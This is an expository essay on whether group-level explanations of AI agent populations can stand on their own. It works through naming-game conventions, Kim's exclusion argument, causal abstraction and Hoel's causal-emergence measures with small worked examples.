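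Sometimes even knowing all the payoffs isn't enough to predict what will happen. In an earlier version of their paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two countries whose AI systems detect the same threat to undersea cables. If both systems wait for human approval, each country's payoff is 6. If both act at once, it is 3. If only one acts, its country gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each system will therefore do what it expects the other to do, so the same two systems could end up both waiting or both acting, like the group with two stable splits. The model assumes that they choose simultaneously and can't communicate. A way to signal that they are waiting might be enough to avoid the worse outcome.

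### Preferences and response rules

An agent's response rule is what it would choose in every situation the group might put it in, such as after two failed games, in front of a hostile majority or beside a colleague about to act. Its preference in isolation is its choice in just one situation. Nearly all the failures of prediction described here come from treating that preference as the whole rule. Flint and colleagues could predict the groups well, including those that reversed their members' preferences, when they used the whole rule and how the agents met.

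This is good news for anyone who thinks that dispositions explain collective behaviour, since an agent's response rule is its disposition. But the same rule can lead to different outcomes if the agents see the whole group or only a few partners, if they listen to different neighbours, or if they start from a different split. A prediction needs those facts too, and they belong to the environment or to the group as a whole. (Whether an explanation in terms of the group can then stand on its own is a separate matter, because being able to calculate an outcome from its parts doesn't make every other explanation of it redundant.)

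Measuring the whole rule is practical only in simple settings. Two words and five remembered games give 1,365 possible records, but ten words would give about ten billion. If agents exchange messages in ordinary language, nobody could list all the situations they might face. A developer could instead run a trial group to find the most common situations, then test single agents in those. But it can be hard to judge in advance how large the trial group needs to be, as with the Llama agents that changed their choice only in groups of six or more.

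A developer concerned mainly with conformity can use a test that takes less computation, much like the one Baumann and Starnini used for shared posts. The developer shows one agent a series of invented groups, ranging from unanimous support for an option to unanimous opposition. Asking 200 times about each of 21 splits would take 4,200 questions and would not require running a group. The developer can estimate β and *h* from the answers, then use the formula for the critical value to assess whether a population of such agents could get stuck. The test would need to use the same instructions the agents will see when they work together, because the wording can change the answers.

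## Whether group-level explanations can stand on their own

Flint and colleagues could predict which word a group of agents would settle on from the response rule of a single agent. This might suggest that the group's convention explains nothing by itself, and that any explanation that mentions it is shorthand for a longer one about the agents. Methodological individualists would agree, because they hold that social scientists should explain social outcomes through what individuals do. Methodological holists, by contrast, hold that some good explanations cite groups, institutions or other social facts.

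Individualists and holists have argued about whether group-level explanations can stand on their own since around 1900, almost always about people, and Van Bouwel describes further bursts of debate in the 1950s and in the 1980s and 1990s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences*, some individualists want to do without holist explanations altogether. Others accept an explanation such as "the depression caused the war", as long as someone adds how the depression changed what individuals believed and did. Holists reply that such an explanation can sometimes be complete without this addition, in which case it has explanatory autonomy.

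### The case for starting with individuals

The sociologist Max Weber set out the individualist position in *Economy and Society* (1922). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism*, his reason was that we can understand actions in a way that we can't understand other events. Coughing is only behaviour, but apologising afterwards is an action, because it has a motive that other people can grasp. In Weber's view only individuals have motives, so an explanation that makes a social event understandable has to refer to the motives of individuals.

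The economist Friedrich Hayek made the same point about the price of wheat. Someone might notice that the price moves with the date of the first frost, but they understand why only when they see that an early frost shrinks the harvest, so sellers compete less and buyers compete more. Hayek also described how a path forms in a wood. Each walker takes the easiest route and makes it slightly easier for the next, until there is a path that nobody planned. The walkers coordinate through traces, like the ants on the bridge. Hayek still counted this as an individualist explanation, because every step is somebody's choice.

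Weber's reason doesn't easily apply to AI agents. Groups in the naming game usually settled on M because, after two failures, agents went back to M more readily than to Q, but this tendency isn't a motive that anyone could understand.

The philosopher J.W.N. Watkins defended individualism in the 1950s without relying on motives. He called an explanation "half-way" if it linked one social fact to another, such as inflation to unemployment, and "rock-bottom" if it explained social facts through individuals, whom he considered the ultimate constituents of the social world. Critics replied that this was a claim about what the world consists of, not about how to explain it. Watkins had also conceded that half-way explanations can be true. Lars Udehn, who wrote a history of the debate, pointed out that being able to explain something through individuals doesn't mean that we should.

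Jon Elster revived the doctrine in the 1980s with the help of game theory. *Methodological individualism today* (2012) quotes his view, which he calls "trivially true", that explaining institutions and social change means showing how they arise from individuals' actions and interactions. He also makes a more substantial, practical argument that predicting a group's behaviour from its common interest would often fail. The economist Mancur Olson had shown that people who share an interest may do nothing to promote it, because each gains by leaving the work to others. In the same way, five agents can all prefer a full lake and still empty it.

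### Coleman's diagram

The sociologist James Coleman drew the best-known picture of how an individualist explanation should run. Ylikoski (2021), in *Understanding the Coleman boat*, traces the diagram to a paper from 1986. It has group-level facts at the top and individuals at the bottom, and the explanation goes down, along and up again:

1. A group condition changes individuals' situations, meaning what they believe, want or can do.
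2. The individuals act in response to their situations.
3. Their actions combine to produce a group outcome.

In the usual example, the Protestant ethic gave people new values, these values led them to new kinds of economic behaviour, and this behaviour produced capitalism. The conforming agents that De Marzo and colleagues studied fit the diagram even better. Each agent sees how the group is currently split and chooses in response, which helps produce the split that the agents see next.

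A fourth arrow in the diagram runs directly from the group condition to the group outcome. Individualists treat it as a summary of the other three and warn that the relationship it shows can stop holding. In the 1960s, many economists believed that governments could reliably trade higher inflation for lower unemployment, but in the 1970s both rose. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that such regularities depend on how people respond to a policy, and that these responses change when the policy does.

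The same thing could happen to a population of agents. In the earlier example, the strength of conformity (β) was 1.5, and a group that started with 40% on the first option ended with about 8%. If a developer updated the model and β fell to 0.9, the same start would lead to about 62%. Testing the new model's responses would give warning of this change, but knowing only the group-level rule that a 40% start leads to 8% would not.

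This is a good reason to look at individuals whenever the agents may change. It is less clearly a reason to think group-level explanations are always incomplete, because regularities about individuals break too. For example, rewording the instructions changed how strongly De Marzo's agents conformed. If an explanation had to describe everything that could make it fail, an explanation about agents would also have to describe the numbers inside the model and the chips it runs on. Holists use this regress to argue that we can't always demand the underlying mechanism. In an example from the philosopher Harold Kincaid, a ball breaks a window, and most people accept the ball as the explanation without hearing about the structure of glass.

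Adding the mechanism can even make an explanation less general. The philosopher Julian Reiss points out that an increase in the money supply tends to raise prices, and can do so through several different chains of individual decisions. An explanation that specifies one of those chains no longer covers cases that involve the others. Similarly, agents in the naming game reached agreement because they remembered recent partners and gained points for matching, while De Marzo's agents did so because they could see everyone and tended to follow the majority. The explanation that small leads grow when agents copy common choices covers both cases.

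*The Palgrave Handbook of Methodological Individualism, Volume 2* discusses the philosopher Daniel Little's similar view that one social condition can directly explain another. In his example, falling social isolation causes rising hostility between groups. An individualist can fairly ask what this claim assumes about people, since less isolated groups might instead have become friends. If the answer matters to the question being studied, the explanation needs the lower part of Coleman's diagram.

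### Many arrangements, one convention

Few holists today believe that a nation or a market has powers that override those of its members. Most accept that social facts supervene on facts about individuals, meaning that nothing can differ at the group level unless something differs at the individual level. A football club can't turn into a golf club unless its members change some of their beliefs, plans or relations with one another. *Rescuing Ontological Individualism* describes it as the received view that this dependence doesn't commit anyone to individualist explanations.

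The main reason to think group-level explanations can stand on their own is multiple realisability, which means that many different combinations of individual states can make up the same group-level state. For example, quite different sets of people, with different beliefs and customs, can each make up a church. An older argument for holism builds on this. To replace a theory about churches with a theory about individuals, we would have to link the word "church" to a single description of individuals, but there is only an open-ended list of alternative descriptions.

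The combinations of agent states that realise a convention can be finite in number but far too many to list. In a two-word naming game with 24 agents, each agent has one of 1,365 possible records of its recent games, which gives up to about 10^75 combinations. But a short program could check whether nearly every agent in any given combination would choose the word M next, so the individualist can define a convention in terms of agents without listing the combinations. Multiple realisability shows that no particular combination is the convention. It leaves open whether the convention explains anything that the particular combination doesn't.

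### Unemployment and crime

Pettit and Frank Jackson argue that a group-level explanation adds to an individual-level one because the two give different information. Suppose that crime rises after unemployment rises. The individualist explanation is that particular people lost their jobs, became frustrated and turned to crime. The holist explanation adds that if those people had kept their jobs, others would have lost theirs and some of them would have turned to crime instead. Jackson and Pettit call this a program explanation. A computer program ensures a result even though the circuits physically produce it, and in the same way the rise in unemployment ensures that somebody or other will commit more crimes.

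Both kinds of information are useful, but to different people. The unemployment rate is little help to a detective who wants to know who broke into a shop, and a list of burglars is little help to a finance minister. Erik Weber and Jeroen Van Bouwel have objected that practical interests like these, rather than the explanations themselves, may determine which information is worth having.

An individualist can also reply that what other people would have done is a fact about individuals. That is true, but the explanation then has to include everyone who might have taken the place of the people who committed the crimes, and the easiest way to summarise what those people have in common is to mention unemployment.

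List and Spiekermann (2013), in *Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science*, turn this idea into a test. They accept that political events result from individuals' attitudes and behaviour, but argue that some still require a holist explanation. A group property causes an effect only if the effect systematically occurs when the property is present and not when it is absent. A holist explanation also requires that different individual-level facts could make up the property, and that the effect persists when those facts change. If the effect doesn't persist, they call for an individualist explanation.

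Granovetter's two imaginary crowds show that whether a group-level explanation can stand on its own depends on which group property it uses. The average threshold is not enough to explain the outcome, because nearly the same average went with a full riot in one crowd and a single broken window in the other. The absence of a gap among the thresholds is enough, because when a crowd has every threshold from 0 to 99, everyone ends up rioting no matter who has which threshold.

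List and Spiekermann use the failed climate summit in Copenhagen as an illustration. They suggest that it failed partly because it had so many parties and no common interest, and that somewhat different delegates would have failed too. This is plausible, but nobody can hold the summit again with other delegates to check, whereas researchers can rerun a group of AI agents with different members.

### Kim's exclusion argument

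A well-known argument in the philosophy of mind threatens all such claims. Jaegwon Kim asked how an intention could cause an arm to move if the state of the brain was already enough to move it. Applied to a group of agents, his argument runs as follows:

1. A convention supervenes on the agents' states but is not identical to them.
2. The agents' states are causally sufficient for what happens next.
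3. If one property is causally sufficient for an effect, no different property that supervenes on it causes that effect.
4. Therefore, the convention does not cause what happens next.

The third premise is the exclusion principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* calls the argument based on it the leading objection to the view that mental states have effects without being identical to physical ones. Fuller versions of the principle make an exception for effects with two separate causes, as when two members of a firing squad each fire a fatal shot. This exception doesn't cover a convention and the states of its agents, because the convention can't exist without agents whose states make it up.

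Individualists who use this argument against groups may undermine their own position. An agent's choice depends on the numbers inside its model and the electrical states of a computer, which are enough to produce the next word. By the same reasoning, those states would rule out the agent's own dispositions as an explanation, leaving only physical explanations.

The second premise is also harder to defend for groups than for brains. Kim could appeal to the widely held view that every physical event with a cause has a sufficient physical cause. No similar principle holds for agents, because what they do next depends not only on their own states but also on the files they find, the stock of fish and whether the power stays on. The premise is plausible only if "the agents' states" includes their surroundings.

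### Causes that fit their effects

List and Menzies (2009) reject the third premise in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*. Their best example comes from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things sees a crimson target and pecks. The target's being crimson was sufficient for the peck, and its redness supervenes on its being crimson. The exclusion principle therefore implies that the redness didn't cause the peck, even though the pigeon would also have pecked at a scarlet target.

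On List and Menzies's account, the presence of *F* causes the presence of *G* if it makes a difference in the following sense:

- in every relevantly similar situation where *F* is present, *G* is present;
- in every relevantly similar situation where *F* is absent, *G* is absent.

Redness meets both conditions. Crimson fails the second, because the pigeon still pecks in some similar situations where the target is a different red. The conditions also rule out causes that are too vague. If a drug cures an illness at any dose from 150 mg upwards but at no lower dose, the difference-maker is a dose of at least 150 mg. "More than 50 mg" fails the first condition, because 100 mg doesn't cure anyone, and "exactly 150 mg" fails the second, because 200 mg also works.

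List and Menzies apply this to an experiment in which Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech recorded neurons in monkeys that were about to reach for one of eight targets. A program predicted the target from the average firing rates with 67.5% accuracy. Many sequences of firing give the same average, so a monkey's intention to reach for a piece of fruit can take many forms in its neurons. If one form had not occurred, another probably would have, and the monkey would still have reached for the fruit. The intention therefore made the difference, not the exact sequence of firing. List and Menzies call this downwards exclusion, because the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one.

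They don't claim that this always happens. A pigeon that pecks only at crimson responds to the shade, so the target's redness is not the cause. Both levels can also count as causes, when any small change in how the higher-level property is made up would remove the effect.

Kim would not accept this as a refutation. He understood causation as production, in which a cause brings about its effect rather than merely making a difference to it. List and Menzies reply that nobody has explained production clearly, and that something can be enough for an effect without causing it. For example, taking a contraceptive pill is enough to ensure that a man doesn't get pregnant, but the pill isn't the cause, because he wouldn't have got pregnant without it.

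### A newcomer among ten agents

Suppose ten agents choose between the letters M and Q, and agents 1 to 6 use M. A newcomer chooses M if more than half of the agents it can see use M, and otherwise chooses Q. Exactly six of ten agents can use M in 210 ways. The table shows how many of these ways would lead the newcomer to choose M.

| Agents the newcomer can see | Arrangements that lead it to M | What makes the difference |
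|---|---|---|
| All ten | 210 | Whether most of the group uses M |
| Three particular agents | 140 | Whether most of those three use M |
| Only agent 1 | 126 | Whether agent 1 uses M |

In the first row, the convention passes List and Menzies's test because the newcomer uses M whenever most of the group does, and not otherwise. The exact arrangement of which agents use M fails the test, because the newcomer would have made the same choice if agent 7 had also used M. The middle row also needs a group-level explanation, but the relevant group has only three agents. In the last row, the individualist is right, because the group's majority doesn't settle what the newcomer does and the explanation has to mention agent 1.

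Whether a convention explains what an agent does therefore depends on what the agent can see and how it responds. De Marzo's agents saw everyone, so the overall share was the right thing to cite. In the communities that El and colleagues studied, agents heard only from their own connections, so citing only the community's average opinion would have left out who each agent heard from, which made a difference.

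These agents also choose probabilistically, which the simple version of the test does not account for. List and Menzies think their account extends easily to such cases, although their results about exclusion would be harder to generalise.

A more serious difficulty is deciding which situations count as similar. In the case where the newcomer sees all ten agents, agent 1's choice also made a difference if the other nine choices are held fixed. If agent 1 had used Q, only five agents would have used M, and the newcomer would have chosen Q. If nine agents had used M, no single agent's choice would have made a difference. List and Menzies accept that the context, and sometimes the conventions of a science, determine what may vary.

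Other philosophers doubt the whole approach. McDonnell (2016) argues that requiring causes to fit their effects so closely is a fault in a theory of causation, and that anyone defending higher-level causes should use a different theory. The requirement implies, oddly, that the exact arrangement of agents in front of the newcomer didn't cause its choice. Jackson and Pettit's position avoids this result. *Experiments on Causal Exclusion* counts them among the philosophers who accept causes at both levels. Jäger, in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, develops a rival theory from Yablo's work and questions whether the exclusion principle is false even for difference-making.

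List and Menzies's answer is the useful one for someone who wants to change what newcomers do, whether or not Kim is right about production. Swapping the letters of agents 6 and 7 would have no effect on newcomers, but persuading enough agents to switch letters would change the majority and therefore what newcomers do.

### What counts as a fact about an individual

The newcomer's choice in the last row of the table depends on agent 1 and on the fact that the newcomer can see only agent 1. Individualists might call this limited view a fact about the newcomer, while holists might call it a fact about the network. Holists usually count the structure of a network as a social phenomenon, along with roles, rules and organisations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the two sides often talk past each other because individualists count many roles and rules as properties of individuals.

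Little raises the same problem for supervenience in *Supervenience of the social?* (2013), where he asks whether "the states of the individuals" means all their characteristics, including unknown ones, or only those on a specific list. The answer matters in the lake example, where five agents that take 10 tons each are fishing sustainably if the lake holds 100 tons and overfishing if it holds 80. If they don't know the stock, every fact about the agents themselves could be the same in both cases. Whether the group is overfishing therefore supervenes on the agents and the lake together, not on the agents alone.

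In *Ontological Individualism Reconsidered*, the philosopher Brian Epstein argues that facts about individuals don't determine all social facts, even if we include people's local surroundings. The view that they do is true only if we weaken it to mean that physical facts determine everything, and then it is no longer about individuals.

The more facts an individualist counts as individual-level, the easier individualism is to defend and the less it rules out. If those facts include every agent, connection and rule, as well as the state of the lake, they determine what happens, and hardly any holist would deny it. Elster's "trivially true" fits this broad version. If they include only each agent's dispositions and memory, individualism is a substantial claim, but it is false because what happens also depends on the lake.

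If we accept the generous version, the remaining dispute is about which facts to pick out. The list of thresholds in Granovetter's crowd contains the gap, but also many details that could have been different without changing the size of the riot. Naming the gap identifies the feature that mattered, which the list alone doesn't do.

### Running a population again

In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau called a pattern weakly emergent if it follows from the states of the parts, the rules that govern them and the outside conditions, but simulating the process is the only way to derive it.

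The Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, is a standard example of simple rules producing behaviour that is hard to predict. Each square of a grid is live or dead. A live square stays live only if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead one comes to life only if it has exactly three. One arrangement of five live squares keeps changing for 1,103 steps before settling down. The rules and the five squares determine that number, but the only known way to find it is to run the game.

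Populations of AI agents suit this kind of study because a researcher can save every agent's memory and every shared file, then rerun the population from that moment. If the random choices are also fixed, the same convention should appear again. An individualist can point out that the computer contained only agents, their surroundings and some rules, so nothing else was needed to produce the convention. Holists who accept supervenience already agree with this.

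A replay by itself shows *that* the convention arises, not which of the thousands of details it depends on. To find out, the researcher has to change something. Suppose that 40% of a group favours one option, and the researcher runs it again with the same 40% but different agents holding each opinion. If the outcome is the same every time, the share passes List and Spiekermann's test. If it changes, the explanation has to say who held which opinion. Replays can therefore favour either side, depending on the population. (Causal abstraction and a measure called effective information offer more general ways to compare two levels of description.)

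Weak emergence can count against holism rather than for it. De Marzo's equation predicts whether a large group will get stuck without simulating any agents, so this pattern isn't weakly emergent in Bedau's sense. The shortcut works because it replaces the individual choices with one group-level number, the balance between the two options. Where a pattern can be predicted only by simulation, as with the 1,103 steps, there may be no such number, which would leave the holist without a short explanation. The same process can have both kinds of feature. On the ants' bridge, the crowding was predictable, although the winning branch was not.

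### Agent societies that researchers call irreducible

Two papers from 2026 describe collective patterns among AI agents as irreducible. The word has several meanings, which need different evidence.

| What "irreducible" might mean | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Tests of single agents don't reveal the pattern | A group departs from what its members prefer alone |
| The agents, their relations and their surroundings don't determine the pattern | Two populations differ in the pattern and in nothing else |
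| The group property makes the difference, not its details | The effect survives when the details change |

Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, argue that researchers should study societies of agents as a subject in its own right. They propose that a population is a society only if its members have their own objectives, share rules, decide for themselves, and interact in large numbers over time. The last condition also requires patterns that cannot be reduced to the individual members. They say that no existing population meets all four conditions. Any society of agents would therefore have irreducible patterns by definition, but the definition does not show that such a society will ever exist.

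Lee and colleagues rely on other researchers' experiments. They cite Ashery and colleagues for collective biases "untraceable to individual agents". But the bias towards M in the naming game came from the agents' individual responses, so the group's behaviour is "irreducible" only in the sense that it can't be predicted from an agent's first choice. Lee and colleagues also cite a study in which identical agents took on different roles. An individualist can explain this too, because agents that start out identical soon have different partners and different memories.

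The weaker sense is enough to support their most important practical conclusion, that aligning agents one at a time doesn't guarantee a well-behaved population. A developer who accepts this can still look for the cause of the population's behaviour in the agents' response rules.

Auber (2026), in *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks*, reports sessions with the Poietic Generator, a shared canvas on which each agent controls a grid of 20 by 20 pixels and nobody sets a goal for the picture. At first, 25 agents produced elaborate drawings that had little to do with one another. When Auber limited how much they could describe, their drawings became more alike and some agents began to attract more attention. In the last phase, the agents also predicted the state of the canvas and could see themselves ranked by accuracy. A clear hierarchy then formed, with the best predictors at the top.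 Auber calls such hierarchies an "irreducible emergent property" of interacting systems that make predictions, but presents the sessions as an exploration, not a demonstration.

Because the agents were equivalent and the network favoured none of them, no difference in their initial dispositions explains why one rose above another. Likewise, no initial difference between the two branches of the ants' bridge explains why the ants came to favour one. But the last phase also gave agents a visible ranking and a preference for imitating some agents over others. An agent that happened to predict well early on would attract imitators, and their imitation could make the canvas easier for that agent to predict. Each step is something an agent does in response to what it sees, so the hierarchy fits Coleman's diagram.

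Auber's sessions therefore don't show that the hierarchy is irreducible in either of the stronger senses. To test whether it makes a difference as a group property, Auber could restart the same agents many times, so that different ones reached the top, and measure how quickly the drawings came to resemble one another. If the speed depended on how steep the hierarchy was and not on which agent led it, the hierarchy would explain the speed better than the leader's identity would.

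## How to test whether a group-level description is causally complete

A group-level explanation can be complete only if the details it leaves out make no difference to the outcome it explains. Researchers have developed several mathematical tests for this, and the same group can pass one and fail another. Some check whether a group-level model gets the effects of interventions right, some measure how well it predicts, and others score the strength of its causal relationships.

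### Two routes to one answer

Doctors once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but diets that raised it led to more heart disease in some experiments and less in others. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, explain that total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, one harmful and one protective. The effect of raising the total therefore depends on which kind a diet raises.

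Their condition for a good summary, which they call an exact transformation, rules out such variables. It is the requirement of causal abstraction, which the test for group agency also uses: intervening and then summarising must give the same probabilities as translating the intervention and making it in the simpler model. If τ is the rule for summarising states and ω the rule for translating interventions, the two routes must agree for every intervention *i* under consideration:

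τ(P_detailed after i) = P_simple after ω(i)

Suppose six agents each use the letter M or Q. Every round, each agent looks at the letters used by the agents it can see, including itself, and adopts the more common one. If there is a tie, it keeps its own letter. In one version, every agent can see all six. In the other, the agents work in two teams of three and can see only their own team.

| Agents using M now | Using M next round if everyone sees everyone | Using M next round in two teams |
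|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 in 9 arrangements, 3 in 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 in 9 arrangements, 3 in 6 |
| 5 or 6 | 6 | 6 |

If every agent sees all the others, an experimenter who sets four agents to M will find six agents using M in the next round, whichever four they choose. The share of agents using M is then an adequate group variable, as it was for De Marzo's agents.

The share of agents set to M fails this test in the two-team example. If the experimenter sets one whole team and one member of the other to M, the lone member switches back and the total falls to three. If the experimenter instead sets two members of each team to M, the remaining members switch to M and the total rises to six. Both interventions set the total to four, so no model that uses only the total can predict both outcomes correctly.

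But the explanation doesn't have to track each agent. The number of agents using M in each team is enough to predict the next round, and those two numbers have only 16 possible combinations, compared with 64 arrangements of letters.

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) discusses a similar case, in which two advertisements may influence 99 voters in three groups of 33. A model that records only each group's total vote and who won passes the test if running the advertisements is the only possible intervention. If someone could change one voter's mind, it would be unclear which group-level change this corresponded to.

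A group-level description is therefore complete only for a given set of interventions. An operator who can only assign the same letter to all six agents could safely ignore the teams, but an attacker who can take over particular agents would have to consider the teams.

The probabilities in a model can also hide a failure. If chance decides which four agents use M, a model could predict a total of six with probability 0.6 and three with probability 0.4, and these probabilities would be exactly right. Beckers and Halpern object that well-chosen probabilities can conceal important differences in this way. They propose stricter definitions that require the two routes to agree whatever the probabilities are, and that make the rule for summarising states determine how interventions translate.

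Few real groups are likely to pass the test exactly. *Causal Optimal Transport of Abstractions* (2023) therefore defines an abstraction error, the average gap between the two routes over a chosen mix of interventions. In the two teams, a model that always predicts the more common outcome for each total is wrong in 12 of the 64 arrangements, or 19%. If an attacker chose only those 12 arrangements, the model would be wrong every time.

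### Effective information

Causal abstraction can show that a group-level model is accurate, but not that it has any advantage over the detailed one. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that some do have an advantage, because their causal relationships are stronger. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, measures this strength with effective information. An experimenter puts a system into each of its possible states equally often and observes the state that follows. Effective information is the number of bits that the starting state provides about the next one:

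EI = H(next state) − average H(next state, given the starting state)

Here *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Four equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 2 bits, two have 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0 bits.

Suppose three agents pass a task around. In state A the first agent has it, in B the second and in C the third. Each round, the agent with the task gives it to one of the three at random, possibly keeping it. In state D there is no task, and none ever arrives. A system that starts in A, B or C therefore moves at random among those three states, and one that starts in D stays there.

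If the experimenter starts the group in each state equally often, the next state is equally likely to be any of the four, so its entropy is 2 bits. Once the starting state is known, the remaining uncertainty is log₂3, or about 1.58 bits, for A, B and C, and zero for D. Averaged over the four starting states, this is about 1.19 bits, so effective information is 2 − 1.19, or about 0.81 bits.

We can also describe the group as either busy (A, B or C) or idle (D). It never switches between the two. The next state has an entropy of 1 bit, and knowing the starting state removes all of it, so the two-state description scores 1 bit. With 99 agents passing the task around, the full description would score only 0.08 bits, while the two-state description would still score 1 bit.

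Hoel calls this causal emergence because the causal relationships are stronger at the group level, even though the agents' states completely determine the group's state. The group description has fewer states, which lowers its maximum score from 2 bits to 1, but it reaches that maximum, while the full description reaches only 41% of its own. Hoel compares grouping states to using an error-correcting code, which makes messages reliable over a noisy channel. The noise here is the uncertainty about which agent will have the task next.

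### Which interventions to count

In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks the whole effect comes from how Hoel chooses the interventions. Treating all detailed states as equally likely doesn't make all group states equally likely. If A, B, C and D are equally likely, the group is busy three-quarters of the time, but Hoel's calculation for the two-state description treats it as busy only half the time. The difference in scores disappears if both descriptions use the same probabilities.

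| Probabilities used for both descriptions | Full description | Busy or idle |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D equally likely | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Busy and idle equally likely | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Aaronson adds that if the probabilities match, the full state can never be worse for prediction than a summary, because anyone who knows the full state can work out the summary.

Hoel (2021), in *A primer on causal emergence*, replies that using the same probabilities at both levels would be absurd in practice. To measure how strongly a light switch affects a bulb, we would have to count the atomic arrangements that make up "up" and "down" and weight each position by its count. An experimenter would instead try both positions equally often, which requires no knowledge of atoms.

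Hoel's reply is a good reason to choose interventions separately at each level when comparing experiments that people could run. But it doesn't show that a description of the agents' states leaves anything out, because someone who knows that the second agent has the task also knows that the group is busy.

*Causal Emergence: When Distortions in a Map Obscure the Territory* (2022) points to another problem with Hoel's measure, which is that it can favour group variables with ambiguous effects. Suppose only the third agent in the example can finish the task. Whenever it has the task, it finishes with probability 0.25 and otherwise passes the task on at random as before. A busy group then has a 25% chance of becoming idle if the third agent has the task and no chance if another agent has it, so "make the group busy" has no single effect. The two-state description fails the causal abstraction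 test for the same reason that total cholesterol does. Yet it has more effective information than the full description, 0.79 bits against 0.69.

A high score therefore needs a separate check that the group-level model reproduces the group's behaviour. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) requires this of any usable group description, and also limits how much information about the details the description may lose.

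### The revised theory

Hoel accepted that effective information might not be the best measure of causal strength. In *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, Comolatti and Hoel (2022) examined more than a dozen measures from fields such as philosophy, psychology and statistics, and found examples of causal emergence with all of them. They attribute this to the measures' shared dependence on sufficiency (the probability that the effect occurs if the cause does) and necessity (the probability that the effect does not occur if the cause is absent).

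*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) builds the revised theory directly on these ingredients. One version of the new score adds the average sufficiency to the average necessity and subtracts 1. A score of 1 means every cause always produces its effect and nothing else can produce that effect. Hoel still recommends treating all the states at a level as equally likely, but the theory no longer relies on this to find causal emergence. Before scoring, he discards group descriptions that are inconsistent with the detailed behaviour.

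In the original task example, where nobody can finish the task, the full description scores 0.33 if A, B, C and D are equally likely, and 0.6 if busy and idle are equally likely. The two-state description scores 1 in both cases. Aaronson's objection therefore doesn't apply to the revised score, at least in this example.

However, the full description must predict which agent will have the task next, while the two-state description must predict only whether any agent will. A higher score for the two-state description shows that group states determine later group states more reliably than agent states determine later agent states. An individualist can accept this and still use the agents' states to predict, just as accurately, whether the group will be busy.

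The revised theory also drops the search for a single best level. Hoel gives the example of a computer, which can be described at the level of circuits, machine code or the operating system. The theory credits each level with any improvement in the score over the level below it. The group level therefore adds to the causal contribution of the individuals, whereas under the exclusion argument the two would compete.

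In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) extend the calculation to every possible way of grouping a system's states. A system with eight states has 4,140 groupings. In most of them the causal relationships are weak and noisy, as they would be if someone grouped parts of a computer at random. They give a grouping credit only if it scores higher than every grouping that divides it further.

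These tests assume that the probability of every transition is known, which is a hard condition to meet with language-model agents. A group of 24 agents choosing between two letters has almost 17 million possible arrangements of letters, even before counting what the agents remember. For larger systems, Jansma and Hoel propose sampling some of the groupings, but researchers would still have to estimate the transition probabilities.

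### Closure

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, use software as their model of a self-contained level. When a program adds two numbers, the result depends on the numbers and not on the exact state of the electrons in the computer. They look for natural systems with levels that are similarly independent of the details below them.

A group level has informational closure if its own past predicts its future as well as a complete record of the details would. To check this, Rosas and colleagues put group-level histories together if they lead to the same predictions about the group, then do the same with fully detailed histories. If the detailed histories contain distinctions that improve the predictions, the group level is not closed.

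They also define causal closure, which means that intervening on group variables is enough to control what happens at the group level, and computational closure, which means that the group level contains all the computation it carries out. The three kinds of closure make a level self-contained for prediction, intervention and computation respectively.

When nobody can finish the task, busy and idle form a closed level, because knowing who has the task doesn't improve the prediction that a busy group will stay busy. The level is no longer closed if the third agent can finish the task. Suppose the task starts with a randomly chosen agent. Given only the group's past, the chance that a busy group becomes idle in the next round is 1 in 12, however long it has been busy. Someone who also knows who has the task can tell whether the chance is 1 in 4 or zero.

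One weakness of closure is that a description can be closed even if it contains almost no information. If a single state covers A, B, C and D, the group will certainly be in that state next round. Hoel makes this objection to theories based on closure, which identify accurate summaries but don't measure what a summary adds to the causal account.

| Group-level description | Predicts its future as well as the full detail? | Effective information, full and group |
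|---|---|---|
| Busy or idle, nobody can finish the task | Yes | 0.81 and 1 |
| Busy or idle, the third agent can finish it | No | 0.69 and 0.79 |
| One state covering everything | Yes | 0.81 and 0 |

Only the description at the top does well on both tests. It leaves out nothing that matters to whether the group is busy, and its states still affect what happens next.

A group-level description can also predict well only because nobody has disturbed the group. After one round, the two teams that use M and Q always have a total of 0, 3 or 6, which never changes again. An observer who started watching then could predict the total perfectly from earlier totals. But if an experimenter changed some letters so that the total was 4, the next total would again depend on which agents used M. To explain what a change would do, an investigator therefore has to test the group description by making changes.

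### Groups of language-model agents

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) is the most detailed application of measures like these to language models. In its experiment, ten agents each choose a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate and don't know how many others there are. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten respond to "too low" by adding 5, the total jumps by 50 and may overshoot, so groups need agents that respond differently from one another.

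Riedl tested these groups for synergy, which is information that several sources provide together but not separately. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 at random and win if their choices differ. Either choice alone tells us nothing about whether they will win, but the two together settle it. One of Riedl's tests uses the score

S = I(V now; V next) − the sum over all agents of I(X now; V next)

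where *V* is the gap between the group's total and the target, *X* is one agent's guess relative to an equal share of the target, and *I* is the information that one quantity gives about another. A positive score means that the group's present error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate contributions add up to.

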